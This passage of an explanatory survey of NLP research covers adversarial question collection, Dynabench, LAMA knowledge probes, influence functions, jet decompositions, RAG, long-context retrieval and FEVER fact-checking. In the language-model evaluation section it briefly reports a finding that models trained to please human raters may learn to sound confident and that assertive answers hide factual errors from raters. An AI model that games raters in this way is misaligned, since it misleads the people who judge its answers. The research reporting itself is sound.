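3. A program compares the two answers. If their F1 is above 40%, the model wins and the worker tries again, having seen what the model can do. The low threshold prevents "New York City" from counting as a failure when the worker highlighted "New York".
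4. If the model loses, the question goes forward. For the validation and test sets, three other people then try to answer it, and the researchers discard it if none of them gives a matching answer.

The researchers did this with three models they had trained on SQuAD: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. They collected 36,000 questions, 12,000 against each model, for about $27,000.

| Model in the loop | Its F1 on SQuAD | How often workers beat it | Human F1 on the resulting test questions |
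|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5% | 59% | 78.5% |
| BERT | 90.3% | 47% | 76.9% |
| RoBERTa | 93.6% | 44% | 73.7% |

RoBERTa scored 94% on SQuAD, but when ordinary workers wrote questions to fool it, they succeeded in 44% of their attempts. Their questions used more paraphrase, comparison and background knowledge than SQuAD's. People also found these questions harder, so some of the models' failures may be due to ambiguous questions rather than poor reading.

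Some of the questions exploited chance weaknesses in one particular model. When the researchers retrained RoBERTa on the same data with a different random starting point, its F1 on the questions written against the original version rose from 6% to 27%. Bartolo and colleagues suggested using several models in the loop to reduce this effect.

The main experiment trained a fresh RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from one source and tested it on others. The scores below are F1.

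| Training questions | Test: written against RoBERTa | Test: SQuAD | Test: Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 22.1% | 82.8% | 62.8% |
| Written against BiDAF | 39.9% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Written against BERT | 38.8% | 75.1% | 63.6% |
| Written against RoBERTa | 41.0% | 72.1% | 61.6% |

Questions written against BiDAF, by far the weakest model, were almost as useful for training as questions written against RoBERTa. The scores were 39.9 and 41.0, a difference within the variation between training runs. This showed the researchers that such training data does not go out of date as soon as a better model arrives. The questions become outdated sooner as tests. After training on SQuAD and some of the new questions, RoBERTa came within about eight points of human F1 on the questions written against BiDAF.

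In the SQuAD column, RoBERTa's scores on ordinary questions fall as the model in the loop gets stronger. Training on SQuAD and the new questions together eliminated this drop.

### Dynabench and its critics

If a fixed test becomes too easy, one solution is to keep collecting new questions against the latest models. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which Riedel and Stenetorp co-authored, presented a web platform for this. *Beat the AI* supplied the first round of its question-answering task. For the next round, people wrote questions against a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD and the first round's questions. The platform also covered sentiment, hate speech and whether one sentence follows from another. *Dynatask* (2022) added tools for other researchers to create their own tasks.

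Dynabench's main measure is the validated model error rate, the share of submitted examples that the model gets wrong and other people confirm as valid. It was between 33% and 44% on the four initial tasks. Kiela and colleagues acknowledged that the method costs more than ordinary data collection, at about $1 per example in an earlier project compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for comparable ordinary datasets. They argued that the extra cost would be worthwhile if the tests lasted longer.

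One of two serious objections to adversarial data collection concerns training. Comparing a model trained on adversarial questions with one trained on older data does not show that the adversarial part helped, because any new questions might have done the same. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) controlled for this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They gave workers the same passages and randomly assigned them to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model present. They then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

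Training on adversarial data usually helped models on other adversarial tests. For example, it raised RoBERTa's exact-match score by 9 points on the Beat the AI questions written to fool RoBERTa. But on twelve other question-answering datasets, models trained on adversarial data usually did worse than models trained on ordinary questions.

On Natural Questions, RoBERTa scored 51.0% exact match after training on the ordinary questions and 41.4% after training on questions that had fooled BERT. It scored 50.6% when the researchers instead trained it on a random sample of everything the same workers had written, whether or not the questions had fooled BERT. The drop on this test therefore came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. One plausible reason is that a question also counts as fooling the model when the worker highlights the wrong answer, so keeping only those questions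 raises the share of mistakes in the training data.

These results conflict with Beat the AI less than they seem to, because Kaushik and colleagues used two much stronger models than BiDAF. In the table above, only the questions written against BiDAF, a weak model, clearly improved RoBERTa on Natural Questions.

Wallace, Kiela and two colleagues replied that a single round of collection is a poor test of a method designed for many rounds. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), they ran 20 small rounds on a fixed set of passages, asking people to write sentences that do or do not follow from the passage. In one condition they retrained the model between rounds, and in another they used no model. The model trained on the adversarial data made 26% fewer errors on a test written by experts. This is good evidence that repeated rounds help, but the test used the same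 passages as the training data, so the gain may not carry over to other kinds of text.

Bowman and Dahl (2021) made the other objection in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, arguing that collecting a model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. A test built from those failures leaves out whatever the model already does well, so a new model could lose those abilities without any effect on its score. It also favors models that differ from the original one, even if they are no better.

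Beat the AI reports that, after both models were trained on all the data together, BERT scored higher than RoBERTa on the questions written to fool RoBERTa (54.2% to 52.7%), and RoBERTa scored higher on the questions written to fool BERT (65.1% to 62.2%). Either model could therefore look like the better reader, depending on which test was used.

Bowman and Dahl preferred to improve fixed tests. They wanted these to cover the full range of relevant language, have reliable answers, detect small differences between systems and not reward social bias. Detecting small differences takes more questions as systems improve. A few thousand can distinguish 80% from 81%, but distinguishing 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They still saw a place for occasional contests that compare how hard different systems are to fool. This seems the most defensible use of the method, because each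 system then faces its own opponents.

### Letting a machine write the questions

Bartolo's next project made this comparison while trying to reduce the cost of adversarial data. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) used the 30,000 training questions from *Beat the AI* to train a program to write more.

The program picks out phrases in a Wikipedia passage that could be answers, and a language model writes a question for each. Many of these questions are faulty, so six question-answering models check them. If at least five models give the intended answer, the program keeps the question. If fewer than five do, but at least two agree on an answer, that answer becomes the new label. The program discards the remaining questions. This process produced about 315,000 questions on SQuAD passages.

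Bartolo and colleagues then randomly assigned workers to one of four versions of RoBERTa, without telling them which. Workers earned $0.20 per question, plus a $0.50 bonus for each valid question the model got wrong. To keep a few prolific workers from dominating the result, the researchers calculated the model's error rate for each worker and averaged these rates.

| Training data | How often people fooled the model |
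|---|---|
| SQuAD | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and the Beat the AI questions | 17.6% |
| The same, with 315,000 synthetic questions | 8.8% |
| The same, with a further 1.5 million synthetic questions on other passages | 12.3% |

The synthetic questions halved the error rate, a much larger improvement than the human-written questions alone had made. They also raised scores on nine of twelve other datasets, which partly answers the worry about narrow gains, though the experiment had no control using an equal number of ordinary synthetic questions. In the last row, the extra 1.5 million questions made almost no difference on the fixed Beat the AI tests, but, oddly, people found the resulting model easier to fool. Fixed tests can therefore miss differences that matter when people use a system.

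### Evaluating language models

With large language models, the way a tester writes the prompt became another source of misleading scores. Users often put a few solved examples in the prompt before the real question. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, including Riedel and Stenetorp, showed in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021) that changing the order of these examples could reduce a model's accuracy from near the best known to the level of random guessing. An order that worked for one model often failed for another.

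The researchers' solution needed no extra labelled data. The model generated its own test inputs, and the researchers rejected any order of the prompt's examples that made it give nearly all of those inputs the same label. This produced a 13% relative improvement across eleven classification tasks. Because the order of examples affects results, comparing two models with one fixed prompt may partly measure which model the prompt suits.

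Minervini later examined whether the tests' own answers were reliable. MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Minervini and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimated that 6.5% of the questions contained an error, such as a wrong answer key or an unclear question. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. An error rate of 6.5% can decide the ranking of models that score 90%, though it matters little for models that score 50%.

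Open-ended writing has no answer key, so developers often ask people which response they prefer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that overall preference ratings give too little weight to factual accuracy. They also had models write more and less assertive responses, and people noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. This is a problem for training as well as testing, since a model trained to please raters may learn to sound confident.

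Minervini also co-wrote Gema and colleagues' *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), which studied tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model has to count two pieces of fruit, but the prompt also contains irrelevant probabilities or code. The more Anthropic's Claude models of the time reasoned, the more these details distracted them. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions better but tended to apply the solution to a familiar problem when the question only resembled it. Gema and colleagues chose the tasks to bring out such failures, so the results do not show that longer reasoning usually lowers accuracy. They do show that irrelevant text, which misled reading systems in 2017, could still mislead much stronger models in 2025.

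## Facts stored in a model and facts looked up

Universal schema learned to fill gaps in a table of facts. Language models such as BERT pick up facts while learning to fill gaps in sentences. In 2019 Riedel and several members of the group asked whether a language model could replace a knowledge base. A year later, some of the same people gave a language model a collection of documents to search and called the result RAG.

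### Filling in the blank

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences, or cloze probes, that test whether a language model has stored a fact. The researchers made each probe by putting the subject of a fact into a template for its relation, so bornIn(Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, Florence) became "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___". The model, which had no training for this task, then ranked about 21,000 words by how likely each was to fill the blank.

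The main score, precision at one, is the share of probes for which the model ranks the right word first. For Conti's birthplace, BERT gave Rome and the correct answer, Florence, probabilities of about 17% each, but Rome was slightly ahead, so the probe counted as a failure. It would have counted as a success under precision at ten, which only requires the right word to be among the first ten.

For comparison, the researchers gave a conventional fact-extraction program sentences from Wikipedia that stated the facts in question. In a second version, they also matched names very generously, so the program could get credit for finding the right kind of relation even if it attached that relation to the wrong person. The table shows precision at one.

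| Facts | Always giving the most common answers | Extraction, exact names | Extraction, generous matching | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE: places and dates of birth, places of death | 4.4% | 1.2% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| T-REx: 41 relations from Wikidata | 22.0% | 6.1% | 33.8% | 32.3% |

BERT therefore did about as well as an extraction program that was given a lot of help. It did best on relations that pair each thing with exactly one other, such as countries and their capitals (74.5%), and much worse where several answers are possible (24.3%). On 305 SQuAD questions reworded as fill-in-the-blank sentences, BERT scored 17.4%, while DrQA, a system that looks up Wikipedia articles, scored 37.5%. The gap was much smaller when ten guesses counted, with BERT at 57.1% and DrQA at 63.5%.

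A program that ignores the subject and always gives the most common answers for a relation gets 22% on T-REx (first column of the table), about two-thirds of BERT's score, which is a reason for caution about BERT's result. Petroni and colleagues also warned that BERT might have learned which words occur together without understanding the sentences that state the facts.

### Knowing or guessing

A model can guess some answers from names. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) removed probes whose answer was part of the subject's name, such as the maker of the Apple Watch, and probes about people whose names BERT associated with the right answer. The score of the smaller BERT fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. When they replaced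 each name with an embedding of the entity, learned from Wikipedia, removing the same probes lowered the score only from 29.1% to 28.2%. This suggests that BERT did worse on the remaining probes mainly because the names no longer helped.

Petroni and colleagues argued that a single template gives a lower bound on how many facts a model stores, since another wording might retrieve more. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) supported this in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* by searching automatically for better templates, which raised accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6%.

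However, a template can also score higher because it makes a model guess common answers. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that, for asking where someone worked, the template "x was born in y" scored 40%, while "x used to work in y" scored 11%. The first describes the relation less accurately, but it prompts the model to name cities that are often the right answer in LAMA.

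Cao and colleagues then built a test with the same 41 relations in which every answer to a relation was equally common. BERT's precision fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. The five answers it gave most often for each relation made up 52% of its predictions, although the five most common correct answers covered only 8% of the probes. When the researchers hid the subject, BERT's predictions for most relations were still similar. Part of the original score therefore did not reflect knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the lower-bound argument.

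Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" into the probes. BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". On the T-REx relations with many possible answers, its first choice stayed the same in 54% of cases, which was better than most of the other models they tested. A single misleading word could also change the answer, as when BERT's first choice for "Talk? Birds can ___" was "talk".

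BERT could learn negation, but it needed labelled examples. Kassner and Schütze trained a new BERT on artificial text with as many negated sentences as positive ones. It memorised these sentences but did poorly on new ones. It classified new sentences perfectly only after further training on sentences labelled true or false. The rarity of negated sentences in ordinary text, which Kassner and Schütze suggested as a cause, therefore cannot fully explain BERT's difficulty with negation. Kassner later worked with Riedel on SOCRATES, the test of latent reasoning.

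These objections show that LAMA's headline scores mixed recall with guessing. They don't rule out that BERT stored some facts, since it still answered some probes after the researchers removed the easy clues. The models were also tiny by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence about models of 2026.

### Tracing answers to training documents

If a model does recall a fact, it must have learned it from some part of its training text. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues tried to find out which part in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). Ruis was a doctoral student at UCL, and her co-authors included Rocktäschel and Bartolo.

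The researchers used influence functions to estimate, from the trained model, how removing a document from the training data would change the model's answers. Retraining the model without each of millions of documents in turn would take far too much computation. For each document, they calculated how learning from it would adjust the model's parameters, and how much that adjustment would raise or lower the probability of a given answer. They analysed 5 million documents and two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

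The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger, which was asked more obscure questions. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and 0%, even though many of the intermediate results appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

The documents that most influenced the models' answers to mathematics questions tended to show a method. For each of the 20 slope questions, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included code or equations for calculating a slope. The same documents tended to influence answers to all questions of the same type, even when the numbers differed, while the answer to each factual question depended on its own set of documents. The models therefore seem to learn a procedure from many examples but a fact from the few documents that contain it.

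The main weakness is that the study sampled only 5 million documents, a small part of the training text, and may have missed rare documents that mattered most for the mathematics. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the link between questions of the same type supports their view. They did not study harder reasoning or the later stages of training.

### Taking a model's computation apart

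Riedel had listed people's ability to inspect the stored facts as a strength of knowledge bases. In a language model, facts are spread over billions of parameters. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Riedel and Stenetorp, presents a way to separate a model's computation into parts that people can examine one by one.

A language model passes its internal list of numbers through a series of blocks, and each block adds its own result to the list. Suppose there are two blocks and only one number. The first block adds 2 times its input and the second adds 3 times its input. If the number is 1, it becomes 1 + 2 = 3 and then 3 + 9 = 12. The same total is the sum of four paths:

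- 1, which skips both blocks
- 2, which uses only the first
- 3, which uses only the second
- 2 × 3 = 6, which uses both

With *L* blocks there are 2^L such paths. Real blocks are nonlinear, so a block's response to a sum of inputs is not the sum of its responses to each input. Chen and colleagues approximate each response with a jet, a polynomial that matches a function's value and its first few rates of change at a chosen point. They add a remainder for whatever the polynomials miss, which makes the total exact, but the remainder may be large.

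One use is to keep only the paths that depend on a single word and run the whole vocabulary through them. This gives a table of which word the model favours after each word, without any test text. An earlier version of the paper, *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), used such tables to follow the training of OLMo 7B. The ten highest-scoring pairs started as nonsense and settled after about 200,000 of 555,000 training steps.

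Chen and colleagues also compared Meta's Llama-2-7B with its chat version. Training for chat had cut the model's score on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, from 21.25 to 0. But the total weight of toxic word pairs in the table hardly changed, from 0.03445 to 0.03377. With the most provocative prompts, the chat model still produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original.

They conclude that the training hid toxic knowledge without erasing it. The prompts are better evidence for this than the table, which covers only pairs from a fixed list of words. The table also leaves out the parts of the model that respond to context, where chat training could have had most of its effect.

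### How RAG works

A knowledge base is easier to correct than a model because a person can change one entry. RAG gives a language model a similar store, made of ordinary text. Before building RAG, researchers had tried a simpler approach in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020). They added passages from a search system to the LAMA probes without training the model to use them.

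Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, trained the search and the writing together. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, and a version of BERT turned each passage into an embedding. The system then answers a question in four steps:

1. A second version of BERT turns the question, *x*, into an embedding.
2. Search software finds the passages whose embeddings have the largest dot products with the question's, usually the top five or ten. The system converts these dot products into probabilities p(z|x) that add up to 1, where *z* is a passage.
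3. BART, a text-writing model with 400 million parameters, reads the question with each passage separately and gives each possible answer *y* a probability p(y|x,z).
4. The system combines the results:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z).

Suppose someone asks "Who is the President of Peru?" in 2018, and the search returns two passages. Passage A describes Pedro Pablo Kuczynski's election in 2016, and passage B says that Martín Vizcarra took office in March 2018. With invented dot products of 10.4 for A and 10.0 for B, passage A gets a weight of e^10.4 / (e^10.4 + e^10.0) = 0.60, and passage B gets 0.40.

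| | Passage A (weight 0.60) | Passage B (weight 0.40) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuczynski | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.32 |
| Vizcarra | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.54 |

The system answers Vizcarra, although the top passage alone would have led it to Kuczynski.

The sum also lets the search improve without anyone labelling the right passages. Training reduces −log p(y|x) for the correct answer. Passage B supplied 0.36 of the 0.54, or two-thirds, which is more than its weight of 0.40. Training therefore raises B's weight by moving the question's embedding closer to B's. The passage embeddings stay fixed, because recalculating 21 million of them during training would take a lot of computation.

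A second version combines the passages again at every word, which helps when an answer needs facts from several of them. When it wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, for example, the system relied on one passage for the title *The Sun Also Rises* and on another for *A Farewell to Arms*.

The table gives exact-match scores on four sets of questions. The RAG row is for the version with the formula above.

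| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | CuratedTrec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters, no lookup | 36.6% | – | 44.7% | – |
| REALM | 40.4% | – | 40.7% | 46.8% |
| DPR, which copies answers from passages | 41.5% | 57.9% | 41.1% | 50.6% |
| RAG | 44.5% | 56.8% | 45.2% | 52.2% |

RAG beat a much larger model that answered without retrieving text, though only narrowly on WebQuestions. DPR scored slightly higher than RAG on the standard TriviaQA test. On Natural Questions items where no retrieved passage contained the answer, RAG was still right 11.8% of the time, while a system that copies answers from passages would get none right. A year later, Lewis found that RAG scored much lower on questions without a near-duplicate in the training data.

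In the most telling experiment, Lewis and colleagues used 82 political offices whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the same trained system who held each office, first giving it a copy of Wikipedia from 2016 and then one from 2018.

| | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Wikipedia | 70% | 4% |
| 2018 Wikipedia | 12% | 68% |

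Only the documents differed, so they must have caused the change. Replacing them updated most of the system's answers without retraining. About 30% of the answers were still wrong with the right copy of the documents, so an up-to-date source does not guarantee a correct answer.

### Who deserves the credit

RAG is the best-known work connected with the group, but it came largely from Facebook. Eleven of the paper's twelve authors worked there, and three of them, Lewis, Rocktäschel and Riedel, were also at UCL. The system used a retriever from DPR and the text-generation model BART, both from Facebook. The retriever had already been trained on labelled examples for two of the question sets.

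The general idea was older too. In 2017, DrQA used word counts to find Wikipedia articles and a neural reader to copy answers from them. ORQA and REALM, both from Google, had trained the search together with a language model. Some dialogue systems already wrote replies based on retrieved text.

Lewis and colleagues acknowledged these predecessors. Their contribution was to combine a trained search with a general text-writing model, and to show that one design could answer questions, write quiz clues and check claims. They also supplied the name, which people now use for almost any system that looks things up before it writes. Most of these systems are simpler than the original because they put all the retrieved passages into one prompt and do not train the search and the writing together.

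### Reading everything or searching

RAG selects a few passages partly because models in 2020 could process only short texts. By 2024, some could process a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so a user could give them a whole collection of documents. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024), which Riedel co-wrote, introduced the LOFT benchmark to test whether giving a model the whole collection could replace search.

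The models found relevant documents about as well as specialised retrieval systems, without being trained for it. They were weaker at reasoning over long inputs, especially on compositional queries, which combine several conditions or operations as a database query does. Reading a whole collection is also slow, and large collections still do not fit in a model's input. The Wikipedia passages that RAG used contain about 2 billion words, roughly 2,000 times what fits in a million tokens.

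*GSM-Infinite* (2025) includes a less favourable comparison on LOFT, using the open model Llama 3.1 70B and collections of 128,000 tokens. The model either read the whole collection, received passages from a single search, or used an interactive system that could search repeatedly. The table shows some of the scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Whole collection | One search | Interactive search |
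|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| HotpotQA, multi-hop questions | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| MuSiQue, multi-hop questions | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| QAMPARI, questions with many answers | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| QUEST, questions that combine conditions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

The model did better with a single search than when it read everything on ten of the twelve tasks, and equally well on another. The differences were small for simple questions and large for QAMPARI and QUEST, which fits LOFT's finding about compositional queries. These results come from only one model, and a model that handles long texts better might not have needed the search.

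Interactive search is the closest of the three to how AI agents now use retrieval. An agent writes a query, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. In this experiment, interactive search did better than a single search on five of the twelve tasks. It did worst on multi-hop questions, where it should help most because the first result can supply the name to look up next. Agents of late 2026 run on much stronger models, so the scores are a poor guide to what those agents can do. The scores do show that extra searches can make answers worse if the model chooses them badly.

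### Checking claims

Fact-checking systems use retrieved evidence to judge a claim rather than to answer a question. The group came second in a 2018 contest that used FEVER, a set of claims that a system must label as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to decide from it. Vlachos, a former postdoc in the group, helped create FEVER.

The UCL system looked for relevant articles, then for relevant sentences in them. It judged the claim against each sentence separately, and a small network combined the judgements. RAG similarly considers each piece of evidence separately before combining the results, but it learns from the final labels alone, whereas FEVER systems usually also learn from examples of the right evidence.

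Lewis and colleagues reported that RAG labelled 72.5% of FEVER claims correctly, compared with 64.0% for BART alone and 76.8% for the best specialised system. With only two labels, true and false, RAG scored 89.5%. A model by James Thorne and Vlachos scored 92.2%, but it received the correct evidence, whereas RAG had to find its own. On the FEVER development set, searching by matching words worked slightly better than RAG's trained search (75.1% to 74.5%), probably because the claims usually name the person or thing to look up.

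The models tested in *GSM-Infinite* still could not reliably find the evidence. On LOFT's version of FEVER, where the task is only to find the right documents, a single search scored 0.88, reading the whole collection scored 0.78, and interactive search scored 0.73.

FEVER is also easier than real fact-checking in one respect, because people wrote its claims from Wikipedia sentences. Later, in Copenhagen, Augenstein collected claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. The evidence for these may be anywhere on the web, and a system also has to judge whether a source is reliable.
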